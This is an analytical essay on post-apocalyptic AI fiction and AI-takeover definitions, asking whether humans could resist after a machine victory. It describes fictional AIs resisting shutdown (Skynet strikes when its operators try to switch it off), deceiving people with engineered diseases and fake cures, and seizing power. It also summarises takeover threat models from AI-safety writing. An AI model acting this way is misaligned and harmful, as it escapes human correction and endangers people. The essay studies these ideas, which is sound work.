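# Human resistance after a machine victory: what post-apocalyptic AI stories show, and whether people could fight on

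## The setting and the question it raises

James Cameron's science-fiction film *The Terminator* came out in October 1984. In its story, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to get rid of humanity, hunts the survivors with machines for decades, and finally loses to a human army led by John Connor. The film shows little of this war and mostly takes place over a few days in Los Angeles in 1984. Skynet has sent the Terminator, a robot that looks like a man, back in time to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the same future, has followed it to protect her.

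The audience learns about the attack from Reese, who grew up after it and heard about it second hand. He describes it to Sarah while they are on the run, and the plot summary in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* includes most of the speech. He says that the war came "a few years from now", that there were survivors "here, there", and that nobody even knew who had started it. He spent his childhood starving in the ruins and hiding from patrol machines. The machines put most people in camps for "orderly disposal", and he has a brand on his forearm from the camps.

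The audience gets only glimpses of the war that followed. The film opens on a wrecked Los Angeles in 2029, with a caption, quoted in Shmoop's *Key quotes from The Terminator*, about a war to exterminate mankind that "had raged for decades". Much later, as Sarah falls asleep listening to Reese, the film shows a firefight, and a Terminator gets into an underground shelter and shoots the families living there. The film gives even less time to the human victory. Reese tells a police psychologist, who thinks he is insane, that the resistance had smashed Skynet's defense grid ("We'd won") and that sending a killer into the past was the only move Skynet had left.

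In the essay *Terminator vs. Terminator*, Brians (1995), an English professor who had worked on nuclear war in fiction, called the film's future war "barely sketched in" and an excuse for exciting action. That is unkind, but it fairly describes how little of the film the war takes up.

Many other stories, including the film *The Matrix* and the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, also put the machines' victory in the past and follow people who live with the result. Seeing a few of them leaves a rough picture of such a war, in which the machines win quickly, people regroup in the ruins, and the struggle then lasts for a generation or more with the outcome still open. Whether people could fight on like this after a real defeat by AI is a separate question, and people who worry about real AI tend to leave out the long struggle. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden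 Karnofsky compared the danger to the Terminator movies, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win."

### Takeover, superintelligence, resistance, insurgency

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's main sources of power (armies, money, energy, communications) against the will of the people who held them. The philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) counts an event as a takeover only if AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This definition excludes a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule everyone else, as well as a gradual loss of control as the world becomes too complicated for anyone to direct.

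Ryan Greenblatt gives a stricter definition of takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The AIs must end up with "effectively all power" while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions, with no other group of humans controlling them, and they must not have gained that power through deals with people that they then largely honor. A resistance would depend on the difference between "the main levers" and "effectively all power". People who had lost only the main levers might still hold a mountain range, some rifles and a radio network that matters. Under Greenblatt's definition, whatever the survivors have cannot amount to much, because the AIs would otherwise not hold effectively all power.

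Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy. Karnofsky argues that, contrary to a common assumption, AI could take over without it. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, and that many copies could be enough if they worked together. A human resistance facing a superintelligence would be up against an enemy that could outthink every human general. The copies would make mistakes about as often as people do, but there would be enormous numbers of them planning and coordinating without rest.

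Resistance is organized human fighting or sabotage that continues after military defeat. An insurgency is a form of resistance in which a weaker side wages a long armed struggle, hiding, striking and avoiding open battle. Technicians who quietly wreck a data center's power supply are resisting, but they are not yet an insurgency. Reese's side seems to have grown beyond an insurgency into an army. He served from 2021 to 2027 in a numbered unit, the 132nd, under a Commander Perry, and then for two years under Connor, and by 2029 his side could destroy the enemy's main defenses.

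### Two meanings of "decisive"

Whether people could fight on after a decisive machine victory, and whether they could win, depends largely on what "decisive" means. Writers on the subject use the word in two ways, sometimes without noticing.

Decisive defeat can mean military defeat, where states and armies can no longer fight as organized forces. Recovery from that is possible. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940, and in 1944 French and American troops entered Paris. France had allies overseas, though, and humanity as a whole would not, which is one reason to be careful with the comparison. In this sense, whether people could win after a decisive defeat is a question of fact, and the answer depends on things like how many people are left, what they eat, how well the machines can find them and how hard the machines try.

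A machine victory can also mean an irreversible takeover, one that no later human action could undo. By that definition, humans could never win back the world, and no evidence about guerrillas or robots could change the answer. People could still resist, for example by holding out in the hills for forty years and sometimes blowing up substations.

An argument that late resistance fails can slide between a prediction and a matter of definition. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on AI, expects that people facing destruction would resist desperately, and that either they would beat the AI before it got "a decisive advantage" or the AI would set about exterminating them. Levin predicts that late resistance would fail mainly because a society's defenses tend to hold up until they suddenly collapse. But if a decisive advantage means the point past which people can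 no longer win, then they must win before that point by definition, and only Levin's reasons are left to argue about.

The official language has a similar problem. Governments mostly write about "loss of control", and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety group Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of the term. As they read it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. In the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, by contrast, loss of control involves having no clear path to regaining it, which is still a weaker condition than having no path at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews much of the same literature and calls the discussion "both diverse and divided."

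Stix and colleagues deal with this by scoring scenarios on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. The scores give three grades. A "deviation" is a fairly minor event that people can contain easily. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is as severe and as permanent as possible, as in human extinction. By that standard, Skynet's war would presumably count as bounded despite the nuclear holocaust, because people eventually stopped it. The scheme separates how bad a defeat is from whether it can ever end, though calling such a war "bounded" sounds absurd. It has no obvious place for people who survive indefinitely under machine rule, because Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as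 too uncertain to score.

Even someone living through a takeover would find it hard to know whether it was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery will never come. Anyone who claims that a takeover is permanent needs to explain why recovery would remain impossible. A prisoner in one of Skynet's camps in 2015 would have had good reason to think the takeover was permanent, but would have been wrong. Equally, the fact that a resistance is still fighting after thirty years does not prove that it could win.

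### Survival, fighting and victory

That leaves three questions, which the stories tend to run together. Would anyone survive a takeover? Could the survivors fight? Could they win?

Reese's own life shows that the three questions can have different answers. In the camp he is alive but can do nothing, so the answer to the first is yes and to the second no. In the shelter people have weapons and fight, but a single machine gets inside and massacres them, so the first two answers are yes and the third is no. The third answer becomes yes only with the attack on the defense grid, and the film provides almost no information about how the resistance got from the shelter to the grid.

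The point is easier to see with numbers. A resistance can win only if it fights, and it can fight only if people are alive, so the chance of victory is

P(victory) = P(survival) × P(fighting, given survival) × P(victory, given fighting).

If people had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of surviving, the survivors had a 50 percent chance of being able to fight, and the fighters had a 5 percent chance of winning, the chance of victory would be 2 percent. Someone who took the 80 percent chance of survival as the chance of a victory like Connor's would be off by a factor of forty. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each probability is conditional on the previous step and all three concern the same takeover over the same period. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this problem for risk estimates in general, which people tend to combine even when the estimates start from different events or run to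 different dates.

Each question can also be defined in more than one way, even the seemingly simple one of survival. For Sienicki and Sienicki, extinction means that no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left some people alive would not qualify, and anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill the scattered survivors. Greenblatt also requires that everyone die within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, so humanity would count as extinct even if its last 3,000 people were still fighting.

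Whether survivors could fight depends on what kind of power they had lost. Bales separates three forms of disempowerment. Domination is AI systems holding illegitimate power over people, and Bales concentrates on cases where they use it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, including the ability to get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over where civilization goes. Reese's camp involves all three. But people could be disenfranchised without being hungry or under guard, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe such a future, in which humans stay numerous and even prosperous but have permanently lost any say. People clearly survive in that future, but it is not obvious who would start a fight or how they would justify it to well-fed neighbors.

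The same distinctions help define victory. A band that keeps one valley free of machines has ended its own domination, and if the harvest is good, it is not incapacitated either. But it is still disenfranchised, like everyone else. Such a band would show that people can fight on, but to win, people would have to regain the main levers of power, or at least enough of them to decide again what happens to the world. Bales argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. The hardest version of the question, whether people could win with no influence at all, therefore rests on the most assumptions.

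### What could count as evidence

No AI has taken over the world, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different questions. Arguments about what powerful AI could and would want to do bear on all three questions. Histories of conquest and insurgency show what weaker sides have managed after losing a war, but their enemies were always humans who needed food, sleep and political support at home. Calculations can address narrower points, such as how small a population can get and still recover, or how quickly one force wears down another, but they are only as reliable as their inputs. Crisis exercises, in which people play the officials in charge during an emergency, show how humans might behave early on, before they have been defeated. Forecasts and polls record what people believe, which is useful to know but doesn't establish what would happen.

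Fiction needs more care than any of these, because an author picks the outcome. In *The Terminator*, the human victory starts the plot, since Skynet sends its assassin back in time because it has lost. Cameron needed that victory for the story, whether or not he thought it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general problem "good-story bias", the habit of overestimating how likely a future is because it would make a good story. The large number of these stories adds little evidence, because writers watch each other's films, and ten resistance movies are therefore far from ten independent observations.

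The filmmakers meant this film as a warning rather than a forecast, so its events only had to be possible. A film lecturer at Bangor University quotes Hurd, its producer, as saying forty years later that they saw it as cautionary and "wanted people to consider the consequences."

Still, a story can make a vague idea specific enough to check. For all those years, Reese's people have to find food and ammunition, raise children underground, and stay hidden from machines built to find them. Someone could look up or work out whether each of these is feasible, though the film understandably leaves that out.

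## The wars in The Terminator, The Matrix and Horizon Zero Dawn

Reese never tells Sarah the date of the attack, but the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives one. In her opening narration, quoted in Filmsite's *Terminator 2*, Sarah says that the nuclear war killed three billion people on August 29, 1997. That was about half of humanity, since the world had a little under six billion people that year. She adds that the survivors "lived only to face a new nightmare", the war against the machines.

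### How Skynet won

In the second film, the resistance has reprogrammed a Terminator and sent it back in time to protect John Connor, and it tells John and Sarah how the war starts. The American military puts Skynet online on August 4, 1997, and removes people from decisions about strategic defense. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 in the morning. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires its missiles at Russia. John asks why it would attack Russia, since Russia and America are friends by then. The Terminator answers that Skynet knows the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies in America. A user on a Russian Linux forum quotes this exchange in a post titled *Пересматривая классику* (roughly, "Rewatching the classics") and wonders whether the real world is heading the same way.

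Skynet therefore starts its war without an army, killing three billion people in a day by launching one country's missiles and correctly guessing how another country will respond.

After that the films skip more than twenty years. Reese's account has to fill the gap, but neither film explains who kept the machines' automated factories supplied, or how a computer network designed and built a mechanized army after its own country was ruined. For anyone treating the story as a war rather than a chase, this is probably its biggest plot hole.

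The films also never give a figure for how many people were left by the end. About half of humanity survived the bombs, but Reese suggests that people came closest to extinction later, when the machines were killing survivors in camps. In the April 1983 fourth draft of Cameron's script, hosted by Movie Script Stuff, Reese tells Sarah that the disposal units ran night and day and that people were "that close to going out forever". The line is also in the finished film.

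Some of the remaining people survived because Skynet used them to load bodies. Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* reasonably calls this odd, since the machines could presumably have built more machines for the job. Others survived by hiding. Filmsite describes the shelter in Reese's flashback as a converted parking structure full of dirty, starving children, where the fighters scavenge for rats and go out at night. They keep dogs because dogs can tell a Terminator from a person.

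People need the dogs because Skynet keeps improving its infiltrators. Reese says that the 600 series had rubber skin and was easy to spot, but the new ones sweat and have bad breath. A resistance living in sealed shelters has to let people in sometimes, and each new model makes that more dangerous. In the flashback, one of the new infiltrators gets through the door and massacres the people inside.

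By 2029, 32 years into the war, the survivors were fighting in the open at night. The second Terminator film begins with a few minutes of human guerrillas fighting metal skeletons, tanks and aircraft, while a badly scarred John Connor watches through night-vision binoculars.

### What beat Skynet

In the draft script, Reese credits the victory to one man, Connor, "who taught us to fight", showed prisoners how to storm the wire of the camps and smash the machines, and "turned it around". Connor was ten in 1995, by Filmsite's account, so he was about twelve when the bombs fell. He had a head start because his mother had taught him to fight and organize while they were in hiding.

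Sarah Connor trained her son John because Kyle Reese had come back from the future and told her about the war. Reese, who is also John's father, came back because Skynet had sent a Terminator to kill her. Without the time machine, John would never have been born or trained. The film's main reason for the human victory is therefore a time loop that Skynet itself completes when it sends the Terminator as its last move, and no resistance outside a time-travel story can count on one.

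The same loop also creates Skynet. In Filmsite's summary of *Terminator 2*, the engineer Miles Dyson bases his revolutionary microprocessor on a chip salvaged from the first Terminator. He says the chip didn't work but took his team in new directions. Both armies in the future war originate in a fight in a Los Angeles factory in 1984.

The films contain other possible causes, though no character offers them as explanations. Skynet has a location, or at least a few that matter. In the draft, Reese says that his side took "the mainframes" as well as smashing the defense grid. It then captured the laboratory with the time machine, sent two soldiers through (the second, Sumner, "didn't make it") and blew the place up. The finished film drops the mainframes and Sumner. But in both versions the enemy has a center, which a guerrilla army might reach once even if it could never beat the machines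 one at a time. An AI with copies spread over many data centers would be harder to destroy in a single campaign.

Skynet gathered its enemies in camps, branded them and kept some fit enough to carry corpses, which gave Connor thousands of recruits with nothing to lose. The numbers on the prisoners' forearms show that Cameron modelled the camps on those of the Nazis. But camps make little sense as a way to kill people who are already starving in ruins, and the revolt Reese describes could not have started without them.

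Skynet also knew surprisingly little about its target. Reese explains to the police psychologist that most records burned in the war, which Skynet's own first strike had started, so Skynet knew Sarah's name and city but not her address. The Terminator therefore works its way through the Sarah Connors in the phone book.

Finally, the people of 2029 could capture an advanced Terminator and make it work for them, a serious technical achievement for a society reduced to eating rats. This suggests that the resistance had engineers, workshops and electricity somewhere, though the films never show them.

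None of this explains where the weapons came from or how people hiding in shelters became an army that could attack. *Terminator Salvation* (2009), set in 2018, is the only film in the series that takes place mainly during the war, but it can't settle what happened in the war of the first two films because the series had by then moved the date of the attack to 2004.

The victory is also less secure than Reese makes it sound. If the Terminator kills Sarah, there is no Connor and presumably no victory, which is why the opening caption puts the final battle in the present. In the second film, Sarah, John, Dyson and the reprogrammed Terminator destroy Dyson's laboratory, hoping that Skynet will never exist. Both films show people winning before the war, when the enemy consists of one or two machines and a research program.

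### The war before the Matrix

*The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, begins much longer after the defeat, and its characters know less about it. Morpheus, a captain in the human resistance, frees a programmer called Neo from the Matrix, a simulated world where nearly everyone lives without knowing it. Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)* transcribes what he then tells Neo about the past. Early in the twenty-first century, people celebrated the creation of AI, a single mind that produced a race of machines. Nobody in Morpheus's time knows who started the war that followed, but they know that people "scorched the sky" to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines turned to human bodies for energy and now grow people in fields of pods. Morpheus thinks the year is about 2199 but can't be sure.

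The Matrix series does show the human defeat, in *The Second Renaissance*, a two-part short in the animated anthology *The Animatrix* (2003). Robots driven out of human society establish a nation called 01, grow rich by making better goods than anyone else, and ask to join the United Nations. According to the Matrix Wiki, the UN refuses and the human powers attack 01 with nuclear weapons. The heat and radiation do little harm to the machines, which go on to take one territory after another and get better at war as they advance.

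In *The Matrix*, people strike first, with the nuclear weapons that Skynet uses on them in *The Terminator*, but the attack fails. The allied commanders then try Operation Dark Storm, in which aircraft cover the whole sky with a permanent black cloud. According to The Matrix 101, a fan guide, this eventually forces the machines to look for other sources of energy, but it "failed to turn the tide". Both sides fight brutally until the machines win. During the war, the machines learn from experiments on the wounded that human bodies can supply power. Finally, a machine ambassador comes to the UN and demands that people hand over their bodies. It signs the surrender, then explodes and destroys the assembly.

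In the shorts, humanity suffers a traditional military defeat rather than a coup or a one-day massacre, though nobody says how many years it takes. Armies fight openly and lose ground, then try a desperate measure and lose more. Governments still exist at the end to sign the surrender.

Dark Storm also made it harder for humans to fight on. Their own side had killed the surface of the planet, and guerrillas couldn't hold out in hills where nothing grows. By Neo's time the free humans have one city, Zion, which a crewman named Tank says is "deep underground, near the earth's core where it's still warm".

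Everyone else is alive only because the machines need power, but human bodies couldn't be a net source of it. Morpheus says that a body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat, but not over how long. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or roughly 8,000 BTUs a day, so his figure is about three days' worth. A body can't release more energy than it takes in as food, which the machines have to supply. They feed the living on the liquefied dead, which loses energy at every step. Morpheus also says the machines have "a form of fusion", so they would do better to shut down the pods and rely on that.

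Viewers have long complained that the machines in The Matrix would use more energy keeping people alive than they could get from them. This doesn't hurt the film, but it weakens the story as a picture of life after defeat, because machines wouldn't keep billions of people alive as a power source.

### Zion and its five predecessors

Throughout the first Matrix film, Zion looks like the base of a real insurgency. Fighters can rest, train and resupply there beyond the machines' reach. Small crews leave it in hovercraft, broadcast a pirate signal into the Matrix, and free people who seem ready. They carry electromagnetic pulse weapons that can disable the machines' hunters, called Sentinels, at close range. Morpheus tells Neo that a man born inside the Matrix long ago could change it at will and freed the first people from it. He says an oracle has foretold the return of this man, the One, who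 will end the war.

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Morpheus tells a crowd in Zion, a city of about 250,000 people, that they have fought the machines for a hundred years and are still there. Their survival sounds like good evidence that a determined resistance can outlast a superior enemy.

Neo then reaches the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, and learns that the machines have destroyed Zion five times already. The Architect's line, which IMDb quotes, is that "this will be the sixth time we have destroyed it", and that the machines have become very efficient at it. The process runs as follows:

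1. A small minority of people never fully accept the simulation. Their presence would eventually crash it, so the machines allow them to leave.
2. Those who leave build up Zion, free others and fight. Over time the war intensifies.
3. One of the people inside the Matrix turns out to have unusual powers. The resistance finds him, trains him and, following the prophecy, sends him to the machines' central computer, the Source.
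4. The machines destroy Zion.
5. The One returns to the Source, which resets the Matrix, and picks 23 people from inside it to found a new Zion.
6. The founders have no idea that there was ever an earlier one, and the cycle starts again.

The Matrix 101 describes most of these steps, and Screen Rant lists the founding group as seven men and sixteen women. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Matrix Reloaded, The*, Neo's job as the One was to reboot the Matrix, not to overthrow the machines. Neo is distressed and tells Morpheus that the prophecy was a lie and "another system of control," a line quoted in The Take's *The Matrix Reloaded, Explained*.

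This changes the meaning of nearly everything Morpheus said earlier. The legendary first One, who freed the first people and taught them the truth, was presumably Neo's predecessor from the previous cycle, restarting the city on the machines' terms. Morpheus's date of 2199 must also be wrong, by something like five hundred years if each Zion lasted about as long as the current one.

Zion also depended on the machines for most of its population. If the 23 founders and their descendants had grown in number only through births, at 4 percent a year, there would have been around 1,200 of them after a century. That rate is about as fast as large human populations have ever grown by births. Reaching 250,000 in the same time requires growth of almost 10 percent a year, doubling the population about every seven and a half years. Most Zionites, or their parents, must have come out of the pods, where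 the machines grew and fed them before letting them go. A minority were born free, including Tank, who is proud of it.

Morpheus couldn't tell from Zion's hundred years of survival whether the machines had tried for a century to destroy the city and failed or had not yet tried properly, because both would look the same from the inside. He took its survival as a sign that they couldn't destroy it, but he could have known only from a record of earlier cities or some view of what the machines were holding back.

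The machines did not have full control, however, because their arrangement depended on the One agreeing to the reset, and Neo refuses. He has to choose between a door to the Source and a door back to Trinity, the woman he loves, who is about to die. The Architect warns him that if he goes back, the Matrix will crash and kill everyone in it, while the machines wipe out Zion. Neo answers that the machines won't let that happen because they need people to survive. The Architect replies, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept," but Neo goes back for Trinity anyway. The first film presents the machines' need for human bodies as what keeps people alive, but the Architect's reply shows that the machines could survive without them, though in a reduced state.

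### How the Matrix war ended

The machines dig down to Zion in *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) and defeat its defenders, who fight well at the docks in armored walking machines. A returning ship sets off an electromagnetic pulse that disables the first wave of Sentinels but also most of the city's own defenses, and a second wave is already on its way. The survivors retreat and wait for the final attack.

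Zion survives because Neo makes peace with the machines, which has little to do with the battle. Smith, a program that once policed the Matrix for the machines, has gone rogue and is copying himself over everyone inside it, and the machines can't stop him. Neo travels to their city and offers to stop Smith if they end the war, and they accept. He lets Smith absorb him, which gives the machines a way to delete every copy. Neo dies, and the Sentinels leave Zion.

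In the closing scene, the Oracle, another program, asks the Architect about the people who want to get out. He answers, "Obviously they will be freed", according to IMDb's quotation from the film. This is a gain, since people could previously leave only when the machines found it useful or a crew from Zion came for them. But the machines still own the surface, the power plants and the Matrix, and most of humanity is still asleep inside it. In Bales's terms, Zion has escaped domination for the time being, but the sleepers remain under it and hardly anyone has a say in where the world goes. When the Architect asks how long the peace will last, the Oracle answers "as long as it can". In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), set some sixty years later, Zion has fallen, and its survivors live in a new city alongside machines that have changed sides.

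The machines agreed to these terms because they feared Smith more than Zion. If he had not turned against them, they would have destroyed Zion for the sixth time, as planned. Zion's escape is believable, since weak states have often survived thanks to quarrels among strong ones. But this kind of escape depends on the strong side having a problem that the weak side can solve, and Zion contributed to that problem only by accident, through Neo's fight with Smith in the first film.

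### Operation Enduring Victory

*Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a video game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, has two wars with machines, about a thousand years apart. The player fights in the second as Aloy, a young hunter in a tribal society in what used to be Colorado, Utah and Wyoming. Kotaku Australia describes most of the game as fighting giant mechanical dinosaurs, but also praises the audio logs that Aloy finds in ruined laboratories and bases. The reviewer's favorites are about a soldier, his wife, and the people running a war they were losing. Logs like these gradually show the player what happened in the first war.

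The war in Horizon Zero Dawn starts in the mid-2060s with Faro Automated Solutions, a company that sells combat robots. The robots can build copies of themselves, and in an emergency they can turn living matter into fuel. They can also take control of other machines, and much of the world's armed forces is automated. One swarm stops obeying orders. The company's head, Ted Faro, had boasted that nobody could hack his robots, and even his own engineers can't break in, because the design has no back door.

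Faro turns to Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist who used to work for him. In PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn* story summary, he begs her to save the world, and her proposal, Zero Dawn, terrifies him. Her reasoning is mostly about time. The swarm keeps doubling and eating whatever it finds, and at that rate it will strip the planet of life in a little over a year. Finding the codes to shut it down will take decades, and soldiers can't make up the difference.

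The machine swarm in Horizon Zero Dawn wins because it grows faster than people can destroy it and leaves them nothing to live on by the time it finishes. Unlike Skynet, it has no particular view of humanity and doesn't need to outthink anyone. The dogs that guard human shelters in The Terminator would not have helped people who had run out of breathable air.

Sobeck's plan accepts that everyone will die. Zero Dawn is a hidden, automated system that will wait out the swarm, break its codes, shut it down, and then rebuild the living world from stored seeds and embryos. Building it takes time and the swarm is getting closer, so General Aaron Herres, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, launches Operation Enduring Victory, which PlayStation describes as a plan that "mobilized the planet's civilian population to fight the Swarm". Herres expects people won't enlist for a battle they are certain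 to lose, so the authorities tell the public that Zero Dawn is a secret superweapon and that everyone who slows the robots is helping to finish it.

People believe this and fight, and huge numbers of them die to gain months for a project that will save none of them. The experts the government brings in to build Zero Dawn learn the truth when they arrive, and those who refuse to take part can choose between confinement and euthanasia. *Lies for the “Greater Good”* (Austin, 2019) treats the game as a case in the long argument over whether the public has a right to the truth. The case is hard because the lie works and the only alternative the game offers is permanent extinction, yet the soldiers in the audio logs might have preferred to spend their last year at home.

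Enduring Victory doesn't quite count as resistance, because it is a delaying action during the defeat, and afterward there is nobody left to resist. Some of the Zero Dawn staff live out their lives in a sealed bunker. Sobeck dies outside, closing a faulty door so that the swarm won't detect the facility. Faro, out of either madness or conscience, kills the remaining project leaders and erases the archive that was supposed to teach new humans everything the old ones knew. The sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), adds that a few very rich people had escaped by spaceship, but nobody on Earth survives.

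Decades later MINERVA, a part of the Zero Dawn system, finishes breaking the codes and switches the swarm off. The Horizon Wiki describes Zero Dawn as a global terraforming system that "restored life to Earth". With the swarm gone, GAIA, the AI that governs the system, uses animal-shaped robots to clean the air, water and soil. It eventually grows human embryos and has machines raise the children. Because Faro erased the archive, these people leave the bunkers with little more than a nursery education. The tribes of Aloy's time descend from them and hunt GAIA's robots for parts without knowing what the robots are for.

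The robots that Aloy usually hunts in the game are the gardeners, which turned hostile after a breakdown in GAIA, so most of the fighting is not resistance to a machine takeover. Her main enemy is HADES, another part of the same system, which was designed to wipe the planet clean if a first attempt at a new biosphere failed. It is now trying to wake the old swarm and wipe out a living world. Aloy unites the tribes and defeats it, but her victory is incomplete. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Horizon Zero Dawn* notes that her ally Sylens secretly traps HADES in a piece of hardware and takes it away for questioning.

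Aloy also has help that no ordinary rebel would have. She is a clone of Sobeck, and GAIA made her so that the old security doors would open for her. She stops HADES with an override that Sobeck's team had left in the system. The human victory in the second war depends on an off switch built during the first, which Faro's engineers had failed to include in their own machines.

Horizon Zero Dawn doesn't fit well with the idea that people must survive and then fight in order to win. Nobody survives and the fighters all lose, but human beings still get the planet back. Whether humanity won depends on what one thinks humanity is. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, people went extinct and then there were people again. The people who died in Enduring Victory made the recovery possible, which is more than Zion's first five populations achieved.

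### The three wars compared

The dates and numbers below come from the works themselves where they give any.

| | *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | *The Matrix* films and *The Animatrix* | *Horizon Zero Dawn* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the machines won** | Skynet fired American missiles at Russia, and Russia fired back | Machine armies advanced in open war, despite nuclear attack and Dark Storm | Self-copying robots ate the living world |
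| **Time to defeat** | One day, August 29, 1997 | Years or more; no stated length | A little over a year, in the mid-2060s |
| **Who survived** | About half of humanity at first, far fewer later | Billions in pods, and about 250,000 free people in Zion | Nobody on Earth |
| **What kept them alive** | Hiding and scavenging; forced labor in the camps | The machines' demand for energy; heat deep underground | Nothing; stored embryos later started a new population |
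| **Fighting after the defeat** | Up to 32 years | About a century in the current cycle, after five earlier ones | None |
| **How it ended** | People smashed the defense grid in 2029 | A truce, after Neo helped the machines against Smith | An automated system broke the swarm's codes decades later |
| **Outcome for people** | Victory, if the past stays as it was | Tolerated revolt, then an uncertain peace | Extinction, then a restart |

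Only *The Terminator* fits the familiar pattern of a sudden defeat followed by a successful insurgency. *The Matrix* also has an insurgency, but it follows a slow defeat and survives on terms the machines set, until an accident gives the rebels better ones. In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the defeat is total and no insurgency follows.

These three works are the ones people tend to cite, but they are not a representative sample of the genre, and a different three would give a different count. They differ on all three questions, including whether anyone is left alive. The idea of a long war that people eventually win comes mainly from one of them, which gives the least detail about how they won.

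## Stories in which the survivors are divided, kept or gone

Seven more works show how much the aftermath of a machine victory can vary. Two describe long wars, two are classic short stories with hardly any fighting, and three are recent scenarios by people who study or write about real AI risk. Their plots contrast sharply, which makes it easier to see what else changes when a story has no resistance. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common resistance is in the genre.

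### Machines that disagree

David Pulver's *GURPS Reign of Steel* (1997) is a role-playing game sourcebook that describes a world in which players make up their own stories. The machines have won, and they hunt the survivors or work them to death in camps, while small groups of rebels are beginning to form. Players need a world their characters can survive in, and Pulver explains in unusual detail why anyone is still alive.

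In 2031, a supercomputer at a biotech firm in Manila becomes self-aware. It concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years, and that its own best chance is to speed up the process and control it. It wakes a dozen other computers around the world, and together they secretly release engineered diseases. They then pretend to discover cures for some of the milder ones, and people give them more resources in the hope of further cures. As workers and soldiers die, people develop automated factories and weapons to replace them. By the winter of 2033, two thirds of humanity is dead. The AIs first attack openly the following spring, and by about 2037 they have won.

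People in Pulver's world were short of workers, so they built much of the machines' army themselves, an origin that would also have suited Skynet's army.

About 40 million people, or half a percent of today's population, are left at the end of the war. By 2047, when the game is set, there are 31 million. At that rate of loss, about 2.5 percent a year, humanity would take some 340 years to fall below the forecasters' extinction threshold of 5,000. The decline is very slow, even though machines rule the whole planet, mainly because they can't agree on what to do with people.

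Some of the AIs wanted to kill everyone after the war and others wanted slaves. They avoided a second war by dividing the world into 18 zones, each under one AI, so a person's chances depend mostly on where they live. The AI in Mexico City wants to destroy all organic life and has turned its zone into a toxic wasteland. The one in Paris is obsessed with finding alien signals and uses slaves to build radio telescopes. The one in London has claimed the major cities but ignores people who don't bother it, so the British Isles still have an organized human nation. In the eastern United States, people believe they are holding out against the machines with the help of a tame supercomputer, which the other AIs regard as the ruler of the zone.

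The peace between the zones is shaky. In 2042 an experiment by the AI in Brisbane devastated New Zealand, and the other AIs quarreled over who should provide the resources to contain it. Some AIs now secretly help human rebels in their rivals' territory. An organization called VIRUS supports resistance groups around the world, and many AIs suspect one another of running it. Like Morpheus in Zion, a rebel who wins a battle in 2047 can't be sure how much of the success came from humans and how much from an AI's help.

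Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) has a faster war with a clear human victory. An AI called Archos kills the scientist who created it and spreads through the world's connected machines. Cars, elevators and household robots start killing people on a single day, which the survivors call Zero Hour. Cities are the worst places because they are full of such machines. People in the country do better, and the Osage Nation in Oklahoma turns the town of Gray Horse into a sanctuary where fighters can gather. The war lasts about three years, and the reader knows from the opening pages that people won.

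Archos could presumably have killed more people, but it finds living things interesting and wants to study them. Its machines put captives in labor camps and operate on some of them. This backfires when a girl whose eyes they replaced can see the machines' communications and helps the human side.

An army from Gray Horse marches to Alaska, where Archos is hiding underground. Humanoid robots that have broken free of Archos's control join the war, and one of them, Nine Oh Two, destroys Archos. Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, gives people a sanctuary, an army and a target, but still has them win with the help of other machines.

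### Survivors with nothing to fight with

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines win without killing anyone. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer to do everything for everyone. Their orders are "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." Householders sign over their property in return for the service, and the humanoids then take away whatever might hurt them, including kitchen knives, tools and cars. Anyone who remains unhappy gets drugs or brain surgery. The takeover seems to take a few weeks.

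*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups the story with the films *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, in which an AI confines people to end conflict. The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, built them to end conflict after a terrible war on his own planet, and has regretted it ever since. He knows they all depend on one central installation on that planet, so he builds a weapon in a rented room to destroy it from a distance. The weapon fails because the humanoids have already protected the installation against it. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of why he wanted to stop them.

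That is the entire resistance, and a larger one would be hard to organize because the humanoids are in every house and their victims' neighbors are healthy. This is also one of the few stories in which the machines do exactly what their maker told them to.

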